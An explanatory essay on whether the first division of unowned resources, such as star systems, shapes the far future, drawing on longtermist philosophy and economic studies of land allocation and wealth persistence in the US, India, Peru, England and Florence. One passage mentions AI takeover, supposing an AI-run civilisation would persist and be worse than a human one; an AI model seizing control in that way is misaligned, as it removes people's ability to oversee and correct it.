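# Early allocation of resources and property rights as a lasting influence on the future

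## What is the claim that early allocation shapes the far future?

When people first begin to use a resource that nobody owns, some procedure settles who gets it. The new owners can then keep it, sell it, invest the proceeds or leave it to their heirs. Some writers on the long-run future argue that the next large division of unowned resources could have effects lasting millions of years. Their main example is the settlement of other stars. If spacecraft could reach unowned star systems, a "finders keepers" rule would give each system to whoever arrived first, so the groups most able to launch at that time would end up with nearly everything. An auction would instead favor the groups that were richest at the time. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill published by Forethought, compares these two rules and argues that under either one the winners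 might hold their position indefinitely, provided that star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer.

MacAskill thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, will probably arrive this century. He expects it to speed up technology so much that space settlement could follow surprisingly soon. His summary of the essay, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, puts the chance that this AI-driven speed-up begins within ten years at over one in three. That is one person's estimate, but the argument about allocation does not depend on it. The argument would apply whenever a large stock of unowned resources came within reach.

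### What an owner holds

Lawyers often describe property as a bundle of separable rights. The owner of a house may live in it, keep other people out, sell it and leave it to her children. A tenant may live in the house and keep strangers out, but cannot sell it. The holder of an entailed estate in old English law could live off the land but could not choose who inherited it. A patent gives its owner the right to exclude others from using an invention for about twenty years.

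The right to exclude is the one that takes something away from other people. Reason's magazine essay *Space Is an Opportunity To Rethink Property Rights* illustrates this with a plot of land. Once the land has an owner, nobody else may roam over it or pick its blackberries without permission. The right to bequeath lets owners pass on a holding when they die, and the right to sell lets them exchange it for something else. A rule that granted the use of a star system for a thousand years, with no right to sell or bequeath it, would therefore lead to a very different future from a rule that granted all four rights forever, even if the same group arrived first under both.

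An initial allocation is who holds which resources when a period of ownership begins. An allocation rule is the procedure that produces it, along with the rule's terms on sale, tax and expiry. One rule can produce many allocations. Under finders keepers, for example, the allocation depends on which country has the fastest probes that year. Different rules can also produce the same allocation. If the country with the fastest probes is also the richest, it may win the same stars at an auction, and the choice of rule then mostly affects who receives the auction money.

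Governments sometimes choose such rules on purpose. According to a University of Central Florida news article, a 1993 US law authorised the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses the airwaves, to allocate radio spectrum rights by auction. Congress widened that authority in 1997.

### The wash-out objection

An obvious objection is that early allocation will make no difference in the long run. Wars, deaths, taxes, bad investments and new inventions have broken up great holdings before and will presumably do so again. Philosophers call this the wash-out objection. It holds that an action's effects eventually fade until they no longer change what anyone should expect of the distant future.

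The objection belongs to a debate about longtermism, the view that we should be particularly concerned with how the far future goes. Many longtermists concentrate on preventing human extinction because extinction is clearly permanent. In *Better Futures*, the series that contains the essay on path dependence, MacAskill (2025) argues for giving equal attention to improving the futures in which humanity survives. He gives an example in which humanity has an 80 percent chance of survival, and a surviving future would be only 10 percent as good as the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would then gain 2 percent of the best future's value, while perfecting the surviving futures would gain 72 percent. But the larger gain is impossible if improvements do not last, and MacAskill names tractability, or whether anyone can bring about such improvements, as the strongest argument against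 his view.

Sceptics could argue either that nothing people do today has a lasting influence on the far future, or that nobody can tell which actions would have lasting good effects. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, takes the second argument more seriously. He finds the first hard to believe, since a person who knew the true chances of every outcome could surely find some action with lasting good effects. Webb (2021) models the second argument in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*. In the model, an altruist receives signals about the future value of two interventions, one aimed at the near term and one at the long term, and the signals get noisier the further ahead she tries to predict. If they get noisy fast enough, she should choose based on the near-term consequences.

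In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad argues that for most options the probability of a long-run effect drops quickly as the size of the effect grows, and he uses economists' studies of historical persistence to assess this. He allows exceptions, such as the American programme to track dangerous asteroids. The claim about early allocation therefore doesn't require general optimism about steering the future, only that early allocation be one of the exceptions. Tarsney mentions a closely related candidate, which he credits to Philip Trammell: the founders of family fortunes may predict better than chance how their actions will affect distant heirs. On the whole, though, Tarsney finds the record of thinking about the distant future more notable for its failures.

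### Three conditions, and what lock-in means

In the Forethought essay, MacAskill sets three conditions an effect must meet to escape the objection. It must be path dependent, meaning it could easily have failed to happen if history had gone another way. It must last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation, assuming civilisation lasts a long time. And it must predictably change the expected value of the future, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

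For early allocation to shape the far future, its effects would have to last a very long time. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) write in *The case for strong longtermism* that humanity has over 200,000 years left if it lasts as long as a typical mammalian species, about a billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable for humans, and trillions of years until the last ordinary stars form. At 25 years per generation, even the shortest of these spans is over 8,000 generations.

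MacAskill also argues that many sceptics already believe in effects of this kind. People who want to prevent an AI takeover usually suppose that a civilisation run by AIs would carry on afterwards, and that it would be worse than a human one. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow this judgement about the quality of a lasting future while ruling out a judgement on whether, say, American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better one. The argument is a good one against sceptics who make an exception for AI takeover, but not against those who regard all such comparisons as guesswork.

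Lock-in is closely related to path dependence, and writers define it in several ways. MacAskill thinks the central cases are those in which people in power could change course but never do, even though the word suggests a state that nobody can leave. Stafforini and Vandermerwe (2023), quoted in the LessWrong post *What is lock-in?*, call a property of the world locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. MacAskill adopts the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They call a feature locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before that time about how it would turn out in the long run, and afterward a much smaller set of possibilities has more than a trivial probability.

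Under this definition, things can keep changing after lock-in. Suppose ten owners divide the stars, and from that day only two final outcomes are likely, though reaching either will take a thousand years of swaps and mergers. Lock-in happened on the day of the division, even though ownership kept changing afterward. The definition is also imprecise, because "notable" and "much smaller" are matters of degree, and it leaves room for dispute over whether permanent ownership is by itself a lock-in. MacAskill treats lock-in as a large amount of predictable path dependence. He estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

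### The claim in four links

Applied to resources, the argument is a chain:

1. The first division could go several ways.
2. People and institutions go on honouring the claims it creates.
3. Holdings do not converge over time.
4. Who holds the resources changes what is done with them.

The claim requires that the division still be open, which corresponds to MacAskill's path dependence. If one country were certain to reach the stars decades before its rivals and certain to claim them all, no rule written beforehand would change the result. Tarsney adds a requirement he calls complement persistence, meaning that the state of affairs an action prevents must itself have been likely to last. If a finders-keepers rule would have led within a century to the same owners as an auction, through later sales and gifts, then choosing the auction would affect ownership for at most a century.

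A claim survives only while other people leave the claimed thing alone, either because they respect the law or because they would lose more than they gained by taking it. Conquest, revolution and confiscation end claims outright.

Early claims can lose their influence even if everyone honours them, because heirs split estates, some owners spend while others save, and governments tax and redistribute. Ordinary trade does much less to narrow the gap between owners, since a seller gets something of roughly equal worth in return. An owner of ten star systems who sells two still has eight, plus the price of two. This supports Forethought's view that the starting distribution would strongly shape the final one even after some trading and giving. But a large enough gift does shrink the giver's share, so the view depends on owners not giving away most of their holdings.

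Early allocation affects how good the future is through how the resources are used. If every possible owner would do the same things with a star system, its ownership could last forever and make no difference to the future's value. Tarsney's example of something lasting but trivial is a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground, which will probably still be there in a million years. MacAskill's condition about expected value also requires that somebody be able to tell in advance which division would lead to better use.

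Since all four links must hold, moderate confidence in each gives rather little confidence in the whole. If each link independently had a 70 percent chance of holding, all four would hold about 24 percent of the time. The links are probably somewhat positively correlated, which would make the combined chance higher. For example, technology that lets owners defend a holding indefinitely would also help them resist redistribution.

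### How fast a difference fades

A one-line model puts numbers on persistence:

gap after t periods = gap at start × p^t

The persistence rate, p, is the fraction of an initial difference that remains after one period. Suppose two families begin with 60 and 40 percent of some resource, a gap of 20 points. If p is 0.75 per generation, the gap is 15 points after one generation, about 11 after two and about 1 (about 6 percent of the original) after ten. The half-life, the time the gap takes to halve, is ln 0.5 / ln p, or about 2.4 generations.

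The same p can describe different histories. In each generation, every gap might shrink by a quarter, or a war or confiscation might wipe out one gap in four and leave the rest unchanged, but the expected gap is the same in both cases.

| Persistence rate per generation | Half-life in generations | Half-life in years (25 per generation) | Left after 10 generations | Left after 8,000 generations |
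|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 60 | 6% | practically nothing |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 160 | 35% | practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 69 | 1,700 | 90% | practically nothing |
| 0.999 | 693 | 17,000 | 99% | 0.03% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 173,000 | 99.9% | 45% |

At a persistence rate (p) of 0.99 per generation, about half of an advantage from late Roman times would remain today, but almost none would remain after the lifespan of a typical species. For half of a gap to remain, p must be about 0.9993 over 1,000 generations and about 0.99991 over 8,000, which is a loss of less than one part in ten thousand per generation. The loss per generation would have to stay below two parts in a hundred million for half to remain at the end of the Earth's remaining billion habitable years.

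The persistence required depends on the stakes. Tarsney models wash-out as events that occur at some annual rate and cancel whatever an earlier effort achieved, so this rate acts like a discount rate on the effort's expected value. His worked example compares spending $1 million on reducing the risk of extinction with spending it on public health in poor countries. For the version of the model where civilisation spreads through space, the notes to the published text of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* give a break-even rate of about 0.000135 a year, equivalent to a p of roughly 0.997 per generation. Below that rate, spending on extinction risk has the higher expected value. But his example concerns whether civilisation survives. A change in who owns the stars would presumably alter the future's value by less, so it would need a higher p to justify the same money, unless it were much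 easier to bring about.

The table also assumes that p never changes, which supporters of the claim dispute. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill grants that civilisation has been in constant flux so far, but he compares it to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but ends with the ball in one slot. People in the past died, could not fix their successors' values and could not build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes afterwards. He expects AGI to remove these limits. If p varies, the share of a gap that remains is the product of the rates in each generation. Three generations at 0.75 leave 42 percent of the gap, and if p then rises almost to 1, most of that 42 percent lasts for a very long time. Evidence that past advantages faded is therefore weaker evidence about the future than it looks, though those who expect p to rise still have to explain why it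 would and how close to 1 it would get.

MacAskill suggests one way this could happen. The leaders of a world government secure their power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use the twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose, for illustration, that the leaders have a 5 percent chance of losing their hold in each stage. If every stage lasts ten years, 200,000 years contain 20,000 stages, and the chance of surviving them all is effectively zero. If each stage lasts twice as long as the one before, fifteen stages cover the same span, and the chance is about 46 percent. The difference depends entirely on the assumption that the stages double in length, and there is little historical evidence to test it against. MacAskill's nearest example is the US Constitution, whose liberal values have lasted in modified form for some 250 years. That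 is between four and five stages if the first lasts ten years and each later one doubles.

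## Has the way land was first divided had lasting effects?

The history of land is the best available test of whether early allocation has lasting effects. Governments have repeatedly divided large territories under different rules, often side by side, and economists can use tax rolls and censuses to compare the results generations later. The longest comparison discussed here covers just over four centuries.

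Three things can outlast a division of land. The same families may continue to own it. The plots may keep their size and shape even when their owners change. And institutions that developed around the division, such as courts, road networks and habits of trust or resentment, may remain after both the owners and the boundaries have changed. For example, an heir can sell a farm without changing its boundaries, and villagers may still distrust one another after a government expropriates every landlord in their province.

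None of this land was empty. The United States dispossessed Native American peoples before settlers took up plots, and the British in India and the Spanish in Peru ruled by conquest. The "first" division here means the first under a new ruler, so land is an imperfect model for star systems that nobody has reached.

### The Coase theorem

Economic theory gives a reason to expect that the first division of land has no lasting effect on how people use it. According to the Coase theorem, which goes back to a 1960 article by Ronald Coase, the use of a resource does not depend on who owns it first, provided that bargaining costs nothing. Suppose a field would earn $100 a year as pasture and $150 a year under wheat. A wheat farmer who receives the field will keep it. If a rancher receives it instead, the farmer can rent it from him for $125 a year, which leaves both of them better off, so the field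 grows wheat in either case.

The theorem is about how land is used, not who ends up wealthier. In the example, the first division decides who is $125 a year richer for as long as the arrangement lasts. A perfect market would stop the early owner's advantage from affecting the crop, but would not remove the advantage. The result is also weaker for things people want for their own sake, such as a holy site or a nature reserve, because what a group can bid for them depends on how much wealth it already has.

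Real bargaining does take time and money, since owners must find each other, agree on a price, write a contract they can enforce and raise the funds. In *The Lasting Effect of the Initial Allocation of Land*, the economist Paul Romer writes that one of the most basic predictions about competitive markets is that efficient use does not depend on the first allocation. He thinks the land market in Ohio dramatically refutes this prediction.

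### Boundaries

In a large part of Ohio, settlers claimed land individually and without coordination, in plots of varying shape, size and alignment, under a system called metes and bounds. Elsewhere in the state, surveyors laid out a grid of uniform squares that ignored hills and streams before the land passed to private owners. Libecap and Lueck (2011), in *The Demarcation of Land and the Role of Coordinating Property Institutions*, treat this nineteenth-century split as a natural experiment and compare land values under the two systems. They find that the grid brought large net benefits at the start and that the effects persist into the twenty-first century.

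Libecap and Lueck point to transaction costs and networks. Two neighbours can straighten the line between them, but much of a grid's value presumably comes from roads and boundaries that line up across a whole district. Hundreds of owners would have to agree to create a grid, and any one of them could hold out for a better deal.

Parcel sizes have lasted too. Michigan State University's *Settlement of the New Frontier* reports that the parts of the Midwest that began with the smallest farms still have the smallest, and the same is true of the largest. The government sold most of the eastern Corn Belt in parcels of 40 to 80 acres, and few farmers there own as much as 160 acres today. But they farm far more land than they own, because they rent from their neighbours. Renting, the kind of bargain the Coase theorem relies on, lets farms change in size while the pattern of ownership stays much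 the same.

In a 2014 study of the Georgia frontier, where the state gave land away by lottery, Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie found that parcel boundaries had lasting effects.

### Large and small holdings on the American frontier

The effect of large holdings has to be separated from the effect of awkward boundaries, since a rich buyer can also build a large holding out of neat squares. *Land Concentration and Long-Run Development in the Frontier United States* (Smith, 2024) separates them with an unusually clean comparison. The Homestead Act of 1862 offered settlers up to 160 acres for a small fee if they farmed the land for five years. In the same period, the government paid railroad companies in land, which the companies typically sold to wealthy buyers with no limit on size. Near the tracks, the two policies alternated by square mile, like a checkerboard. Surveyors had already numbered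 the squares in each township from 1 to 36. Railroads received the odd-numbered squares, and homesteaders settled most of the even ones.

A square's number is unrelated to its soil, and Smith finds that odd and even squares typically differ by less than 0.002 standard deviations in their geography. But their ownership differed greatly: in Lincoln County, Nebraska, 47 percent of the odd squares were first part of holdings larger than 640 acres, compared with 7 percent of the even squares.

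Smith then uses 2017 tax assessments to compare about 132,000 squares in six states. The odd squares are worth 4.5 percent less than their even neighbours, and they have 23 percent less fixed capital, such as barns and irrigation systems. A mile or more outside the railroad grants, where the numbering made no difference, odd and even squares are worth the same. The version Smith published in 2026 reports the same two percentages.

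His explanation is sharecropping, in which a tenant pays the owner a share of the harvest instead of a fixed rent. A tenant who hands over half of every harvest keeps only half of the extra crop his own work and spending produce, so he has less reason to provide them. An owner who expects this may decide that clearing the land for crops isn't worth the cost and leave it to cattle. In a survey of Kansas farms in 1940, decades after settlement, tenants were 10 percentage points more likely to be working the odd squares than the even ones. The odd squares lost the most value in counties where sharecropping was common, and little or nothing where tenants mostly paid cash. That pattern would be hard to explain by anything peculiar to the railroads.

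Many of the large owners eventually sold to the homesteaders next door, but slowly. In Smith's archival records, the difference in property size between odd and even squares shrank steadily, with no sudden change in any particular year or after any particular event. He suggests that small farmers had trouble raising capital, and finds that owners of even squares took longer to pay their taxes. The Coase theorem assumes that whoever can make the best use of the land can pay for it, which was often false on the frontier.

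Small farmers inside the checkerboard did not gain what the large owners lost. Even squares there are worth less than land just outside the grant area, although the government opened both to settlers under the same policies. The damage seems to have spread from the odd squares to the even ones. If so, simply comparing the two would understate it.

Free homesteads were not necessarily the best rule. *There's No Such Thing As Free Land* (Mattheis and Raz, 2021) finds that areas with more homesteading are poorer and more rural today. Smith draws on a later version of that work, in which small private owners did better than homesteaders. In the two studies taken together, small purchased farms did better than free homesteads, and both did better than large rented estates. Whether homesteading helped or harmed an area therefore depends on which rule would have replaced it.

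### Institutions that outlived the landlords

Governments in India and Peru eventually abolished the large estates, but the regions that once had them still differ from those that never did.

The British raised much of their revenue in India from a tax on land, and they made different people liable for it in different places. In landlord areas, one landlord owed the tax for one or more villages. He set the peasants' terms, kept what remained after paying the British, and could sell or bequeath his position, so in effect he owned the land. In cultivator areas, officials surveyed the fields and gave each farmer a written record that served as a legal title. Elsewhere, bodies representing whole villages were jointly responsible for the tax.

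*History, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (Banerjee and Iyer, 2005) compares 166 Indian districts between 1956 and 1987, after the British had left and several states had passed laws abolishing landlords' legal position. It controls for climate, soil, altitude and the date of conquest. Districts without landlords had 16 percent higher crop yields than districts entirely under landlords, 23 percent higher wheat yields and 43 percent higher fertilizer use.

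The choice of system was partly an accident of personalities. In Madras, the Board of Revenue wanted a landlord system, while the administrator Sir Thomas Munro wanted to deal directly with cultivators. Each side promised higher productivity, less extortion of peasants and steadier revenue, and each claimed that its system followed ancient custom. The board won at first, but Munro then travelled to London and persuaded the directors of the East India Company, who ordered Madras to switch after 1820. This is good evidence that the division could have gone either way. It also suggests that the effects were hard to foresee, since experienced officials made opposite predictions about the same province.

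Banerjee and Iyer find that landlord areas had more rain and deeper topsoil, and higher yields in the few colonial records, so worse land at the start probably doesn't explain why these areas later fell behind. When they compare only the 35 districts that border a district with a different system, the gaps hardly change, at 15 percent for all crops and 25 percent for wheat. They also use the date of conquest as a check, because areas that came under British control between 1820 and 1856 mostly got non-landlord systems, following precedents that Munro and others had just set. Estimates based on that timing are larger but much less precise, and Banerjee and Iyer rely on the simpler comparison.

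Land inequality in the two kinds of district converged substantially after independence, probably because states with many landlords passed more land reforms, so continued concentration of land probably doesn't explain why yields still differed. Banerjee and Iyer suggest that the landlord system left class hostility that made it harder for people to act together and claim their share of public money. The gap in yields grew especially fast between 1965 and 1980, when the government was investing heavily in the countryside. *The Long-Term Effects of Colonial Land Tenancy* (2025) supports this account with data showing that households in landlord districts tend to have narrower social networks, belong to fewer community organizations and cooperate less on shared problems.

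Iyer and Weir (2024), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, extend the farm data to 2011 and find that some of these effects have faded. The gap in irrigation is no longer statistically significant, and the gap in wheat yields has almost halved. But the gap in fertilizer use has more than doubled since the 1980s, and overall yields remain about 20 percent higher in non-landlord districts. Iyer and Weir conclude that policies can erase a colonial legacy if governments aim them at places that lag behind. Their best example is a different colonial division, between districts that the British ruled directly and districts under Indian princes. The directly ruled districts had fewer middle schools, health centres and paved roads in 1991, but by 2001 those differences were no longer significant. Their explanation is less convincing for irrigation, because the gap was already closing in the early 1990s,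 before the main programme they credit began in 1997.

Evidence from Peru complicates the idea that large estates do lasting harm. From 1573 to 1812, under a system called the mita, Spanish authorities forced more than 200 indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Communities just across the boundary sent nobody. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell 2010) compares districts on either side of a stretch of that boundary where altitude, ethnic makeup and earlier tax rates do not differ. Almost 200 years after the mita ended, households on the mita side consume about 25 percent less, and stunted growth among schoolchildren is about 6 percentage points more common.

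Estate owners competed with the mines for workers, so Spanish officials restricted large estates, or haciendas, in mita districts and protected communal landholding there. In 1689, mita districts had about 11 fewer haciendas each than districts outside. The share of rural taxpayers living on haciendas was about 20 percentage points lower in mita districts around 1845, and the share of the rural population living on them was about 12 points lower in 1940. Peru dissolved the haciendas after 1969 and later divided much of the land among small farmers. By 1994, land was somewhat more equally distributed outside the mita districts, where haciendas had been more common, but the mita districts were still poorer.

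Dell proposes that estate owners, who had secure titles and political connections, lobbied for roads that small farmers still use to reach markets. Paved roads reach 40 percent of districts outside the mita area and 18 percent inside it. Soon after the mita ended, Peru abolished communal landholding in the mita districts without giving peasants titles they could enforce, and land seizures and rebellions followed. Dell presents this explanation as a hypothesis. The 25 percent gap does not measure the effect of land allocation alone, because more than two centuries of forced labour could have impoverished these communities in other ways.

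Dell's findings count against a thesis of the economic historians Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff. They argue that Brazil's suitability for sugar led to slavery, which created a steep social hierarchy, and that this unequal society then invested too little in schools and other public goods. The United States was less suited to sugar and developed different institutions. The Indian evidence fits this thesis fairly well. But Dell objects that they compare large estates with the secure smallholders of North America, and peasants in Peru had no such security. Without a large landowner nearby, they were often more exposed to forced labour for the state.

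Large holdings were associated with worse outcomes in Nebraska and Bihar but better ones in southern Peru. These places differed in who had secure title and what tenants could keep. In an allocation rule, those terms may matter as much as the number of owners.

India and Peru also show that early land division can have lasting effects in a way the four-link argument leaves out. Even after the original owners lost their claims, which breaks the second link, the division kept affecting people through roads, politics and mistrust. Such effects can outlast ownership, but they are harder to direct toward a chosen result because they depend on how other people respond.

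### Disputes over method

Neighbouring places resemble each other in climate, language, wealth and much else. If the northern half of a group of 1,000 villages had landlords, the southern half had none, and the south is richer today, the evidence is closer to one comparison than to 1,000, because north and south may differ in many other ways. A statistical test that treats every village as independent evidence will make the result look far more certain than it is. The economist Morgan Kelly has made this objection to studies of historical persistence.

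The checkerboard study is the least vulnerable, because its two groups alternate every mile, so a regional trend affects both. Smith, who cites Kelly, also allows for similarity between squares up to 100 miles apart. This gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, roughly three times the figure when he allows for similarity only within townships. The gap of 4.5 percent is still more than three standard errors from zero.

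The Indian study is much more vulnerable to this objection. Banerjee and Iyer acknowledge that the British chose a system for large contiguous areas at one time, so their 166 districts represent far fewer than 166 separate decisions. Their standard errors correct for repeated observations of the same district, but not for similarities between neighbouring districts. Their test on bordering districts partly answers the objection, but the sample is small. Dell's comparison stays close to a boundary, which helps, but some of her results depend on how she models location. The 12-point difference in the 1940 hacienda population drops to 7 points in her most flexible model and is no longer statistically significant.

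Historians also object that such studies connect a colonial rule to a modern outcome and skip the centuries in between. Dell addresses this objection directly with three counts of haciendas, and Smith does so with records from 1912, 1940 and 1965. For India, researchers disagree about what happened in the intervening period. Banerjee and Iyer find no disadvantage for landlord areas in the colonial data and a widening gap after 1965. Kapur and Kim (2006), in *British Colonial Institutions and Economic Development in India*, find that non-landlord areas did better both before and after 1965. If they are right, the public investment of the late 1960s and 1970s cannot be the whole explanation. Other researchers used archival records to reclassify the revenue system of the Central Provinces and found no sign that landlords had held back later farming.

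Iyer and Weir report that most follow-up studies find better outcomes in India's non-landlord areas. They also cite a 2023 re-examination of Dell's work on Peru, in which Jorge Agüero and José Campanario found that the gap in consumption was as large as it had been 20 years earlier, although government policy had reduced extreme poverty. The Indian and Peruvian effects are larger than the American one but less certain, because they rest on fewer independent comparisons. The cases studied are probably not fully representative, because economists have less reason to study a land division that left no visible trace.

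### From centuries to longer periods

Smith's records allow a rough estimate of the persistence rate per generation, p, because he measures some differences between odd and even squares in the same places at two dates. The table assumes steady decay and 25-year generations.

| Shortfall in odd squares | Earlier gap | Later gap | Implied p | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares with any land improved for crops, Morrill County, Nebraska | 24 points (1912) | 6 points (2017) | 0.71 | 50 years |
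| Value of buildings and other fixed capital, same county | 77% (1912) | 25% (2017) | 0.77 | 65 years |
| Population, Nebraska sample | 25% (1940) | 16% (2019) | 0.87 | 120 years |

Even at the slowest of these rates, only about a third of one percent of a gap would remain after 1,000 years. The estimates are imprecise. The Morrill County figures cover just 101 squares, and the gap there in 2017 might be zero or large enough to put p above 0.9. But all three estimates are far below the 0.9993 needed for half of a gap to survive 1,000 generations.

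A land study could hardly have detected a persistence rate that high even if one existed. If 99 percent of a gap survives each generation, 94 percent of it remains after 150 years, or six generations. If 99.99 percent survives each generation, 99.9 percent remains. After 200,000 years, or 8,000 generations, the first gap has disappeared, while almost half of the second remains. To tell the two rates apart from 150 years of data, an economist would have to measure a gap to within a few percent. Smith's standard error for land values is almost a third of the gap he measures, even with data on over 100,000 squares.

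The Indian data are a reason not to use a single rate at all. According to Banerjee and Iyer, the British had settled the land systems by about 1860, but the disadvantage of landlord districts appeared about a century later, when new seeds and public money arrived. The gap in fertilizer use then grew while the gap in irrigation closed. An early division of land can therefore have effects that appear only when technology changes, so a century without visible effects does not prove that the effects are over. For the same reason, nobody can safely assume that a gap that has held steady for a century will stay the same for the next ten thousand years.

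The rates also depend on what made the gaps persist. On the American frontier it was sharecropping and scarce credit, in Ohio the difficulty of getting many owners to agree, and in India perhaps class hostility. People could weaken each of these causes, and over a few generations they often did. A first division could last for millions of years only if thousands of generations of lenders, buyers and reformers were unable to remove whatever sustained it, or never chose to.

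## How long have fortunes stayed in the same hands?

The claim about early allocation is mostly about the first owners and their heirs, though a division of land can outlast those owners. Economists have linked tax, census and probate records to measure how long families keep an advantage, in one case across almost six centuries.

### A windfall from a lottery

In 1832 Georgia held a lottery to give away land it was taking from the Cherokee. Nearly every adult white man in the state took part, and the prize was worth close to the median level of wealth. Because the winners were random, they should not have differed from the losers in talent, schooling or connections, so any later gap between the two groups of families should come from the prize. Bleakley and Ferrie (2016), in *Shocking Behavior*, followed both groups for nearly fifty years.

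Officials filled one drum with about 85,000 names and another with the same number of slips. Of those slips, 18,309 gave the location of a 160-acre parcel and the rest were blank. A winner paid $18 to register his claim and could sell it without seeing the land. No statewide list of entrants survives, so Bleakley and Ferrie searched the 1850 census for men whose children's ages and birthplaces showed that they had been eligible. They found 14,306 and looked for their names in the published list of winners. Eighteen years after the draw, the winners were still about $748 richer than the losers, roughly five years' pay for an unskilled labourer.

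There is no sign that the gain reached the next generation. Winners' sons were no richer than losers' sons in 1860 or 1870, and in 1880 they were no more literate and had no better occupations. Winners' grandchildren were, if anything, slightly less likely to attend school. Yet among the eligible men, a father with 10 percent more wealth than another in 1850 had a son with 1 to 3 percent more in 1870. Fathers evidently passed on something that helped their sons, but winning $748 did not increase what they passed on.

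The estimates cannot firmly rule out a small inheritance. An even split among the average number of children would have left each about $140, a gain that could go undetected in the data. Bleakley and Ferrie can rule it out only by assuming that the heirs' shares earned much more than 3 percent a year. The prize may have vanished, or large families may have divided it until it was too small to detect, but it did not grow into lasting fortunes.

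### Families that lost the asset and kept their position

Emancipation took wealth from families that were already rich. Before the Civil War, legal ownership of enslaved people made up about half of all wealth in the South, and owners outside the District of Columbia received no compensation when slavery was abolished. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compares white households that were equally wealthy in 1860 but owned different numbers of slaves. The larger slaveholders had lost substantially more by 1870, but their sons had almost entirely recovered by 1900, and their grandsons had caught up completely by 1940.

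In a 2019 version of the study, Ager and colleagues estimate that slaveholders had 38 percent less wealth in 1870 than non-slaveholders who had been equally rich before the war. If fathers passed on only money, about half of that loss should have reached their sons, but the data rule out a loss that large among the sons. Inherited business talent seems an unlikely explanation, because sons also recovered in cities, where the comparison families were often merchants and manufacturers. Connections are the most likely explanation. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families that had lost less than their own, and historians have traced how planter families in North Carolina moved together into textile mills.

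The recovery may be less complete than it sounds. The 1900 census did not record wealth, so the study infers it from each man's occupation and county. A son with the same sort of job as his father but half the property would count as fully recovered. The families also had not lost everything. Plans to redistribute plantation land had collapsed by 1866, and most owners kept theirs.

China's Communist government took the land of families it classed as landlords and rich peasants around 1950, and the Cultural Revolution later disrupted their children's schooling. In a 2020 working paper, Alberto Alesina and co-authors report that these upheavals leveled incomes and education for a time, but that the grandchildren of the old elite now earn about 16 percent more than other people and have about 11 percent more years of schooling. They attribute this to skills and values taught at home and to kinship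 networks that survived the revolutions.

These findings are evidence against the claim that early allocation has a lasting influence. The descendants of the Georgia winners show no benefit from the land their ancestors gained, and the descendants of Chinese landlords are ahead even though their families lost their land. In both cases the family mattered more than who held the land. However, the families that recovered lived in economies where educated, well-connected people could earn a good living. Without such opportunities, a family that lost its assets would have found it much harder to recover.

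### Surnames across the centuries

To follow wealth for longer, researchers use surnames in place of family trees. In *Intergenerational wealth mobility in England, 1858-2012*, Clark and Cummins (2015) track people with rare surnames through the estates they left at death and still find a significant correlation in wealth between relatives five generations apart. According to their earlier working paper, they chose 634 surnames, each with at most 40 bearers in 1881, and grouped them by the average wealth of bearers who died between 1858 and 1887. In that first generation, people with the richest surnames left nearly 190 times as much as the average person, measured by a logarithmic average. Among people who died in 1999–2011, those with the same surnames left between three and four times as much as the average person.

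Economists measure such persistence with an elasticity, which is the persistence rate applied to the logarithm of wealth. Clark and Cummins get an elasticity of 0.43 when they link individual children to their fathers, so a father with 10 percent more wealth than another has a child with about 4 percent more. They get 0.74 when they compare the averages of surname groups instead.

Clark and Cummins reconcile the two figures by splitting wealth at death into a family's underlying standing, most of which the next generation inherits, and luck, which it does not. A prosperous man who dies just after a market crash looks poor in the records, but his children will probably do about as well as his cousins' children. Averaging over everyone who shares a surname cancels out the luck. The explanation also fits the data across three generations. If the true rate per generation were 0.43, the elasticity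 between great-grandfathers and great-grandchildren would be 0.43 cubed, or 0.08. Clark and Cummins find 0.26, close to the 0.23 their model predicts.

Records from Florence allow a much longer comparison. In 1427 the city surveyed the property and occupation of every household. *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) matches those households by surname to the city's taxpayers in 2011. The elasticity of earnings between 1427 and 2011 is about 0.04. People whose surnames were at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earned about 5 percent more in 2011 than people whose surnames were at the 10th. People whose surnames were at the 90th percentile of wealth had 12 percent more real estate than those at the 10th. The pattern disappears when Barone and Mocetti shuffle the surnames at random. The method cannot follow families that died out or moved away, although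 surnames with and without a modern match had similar earnings and wealth in 1427.

These estimates convert into half-lives if the decay was steady:

| Gap | Share of the logarithmic gap left | Persistence rate per 25 years | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth at death, English fathers and children | 43% after 30 years | 0.50 | 25 years |
| Wealth at death, English surname groups | 74% after 30 years | 0.78 | 70 years |
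| Earnings, Florentine surnames | 4% after 584 years | 0.87 | 125 years |

Since the gaps are measured on a logarithmic scale, a family with 16 times the average wealth would fall to four times the average after one half-life and to twice the average after two.

The surname rates are in the same range as those for the Nebraska land grants, so they are also far too low for a gap to last thousands of years. The gap in Florence probably did not fade steadily, though. Barone and Mocetti find much less mobility in the fifteenth century than today, which would mean that most of the fading happened recently. Clark and Cummins see a different general pattern. According to PsyPost, they used the surnames of Oxford and Cambridge students since 1170 in another study and concluded that social mobility in England is not much greater now than before industrialisation.

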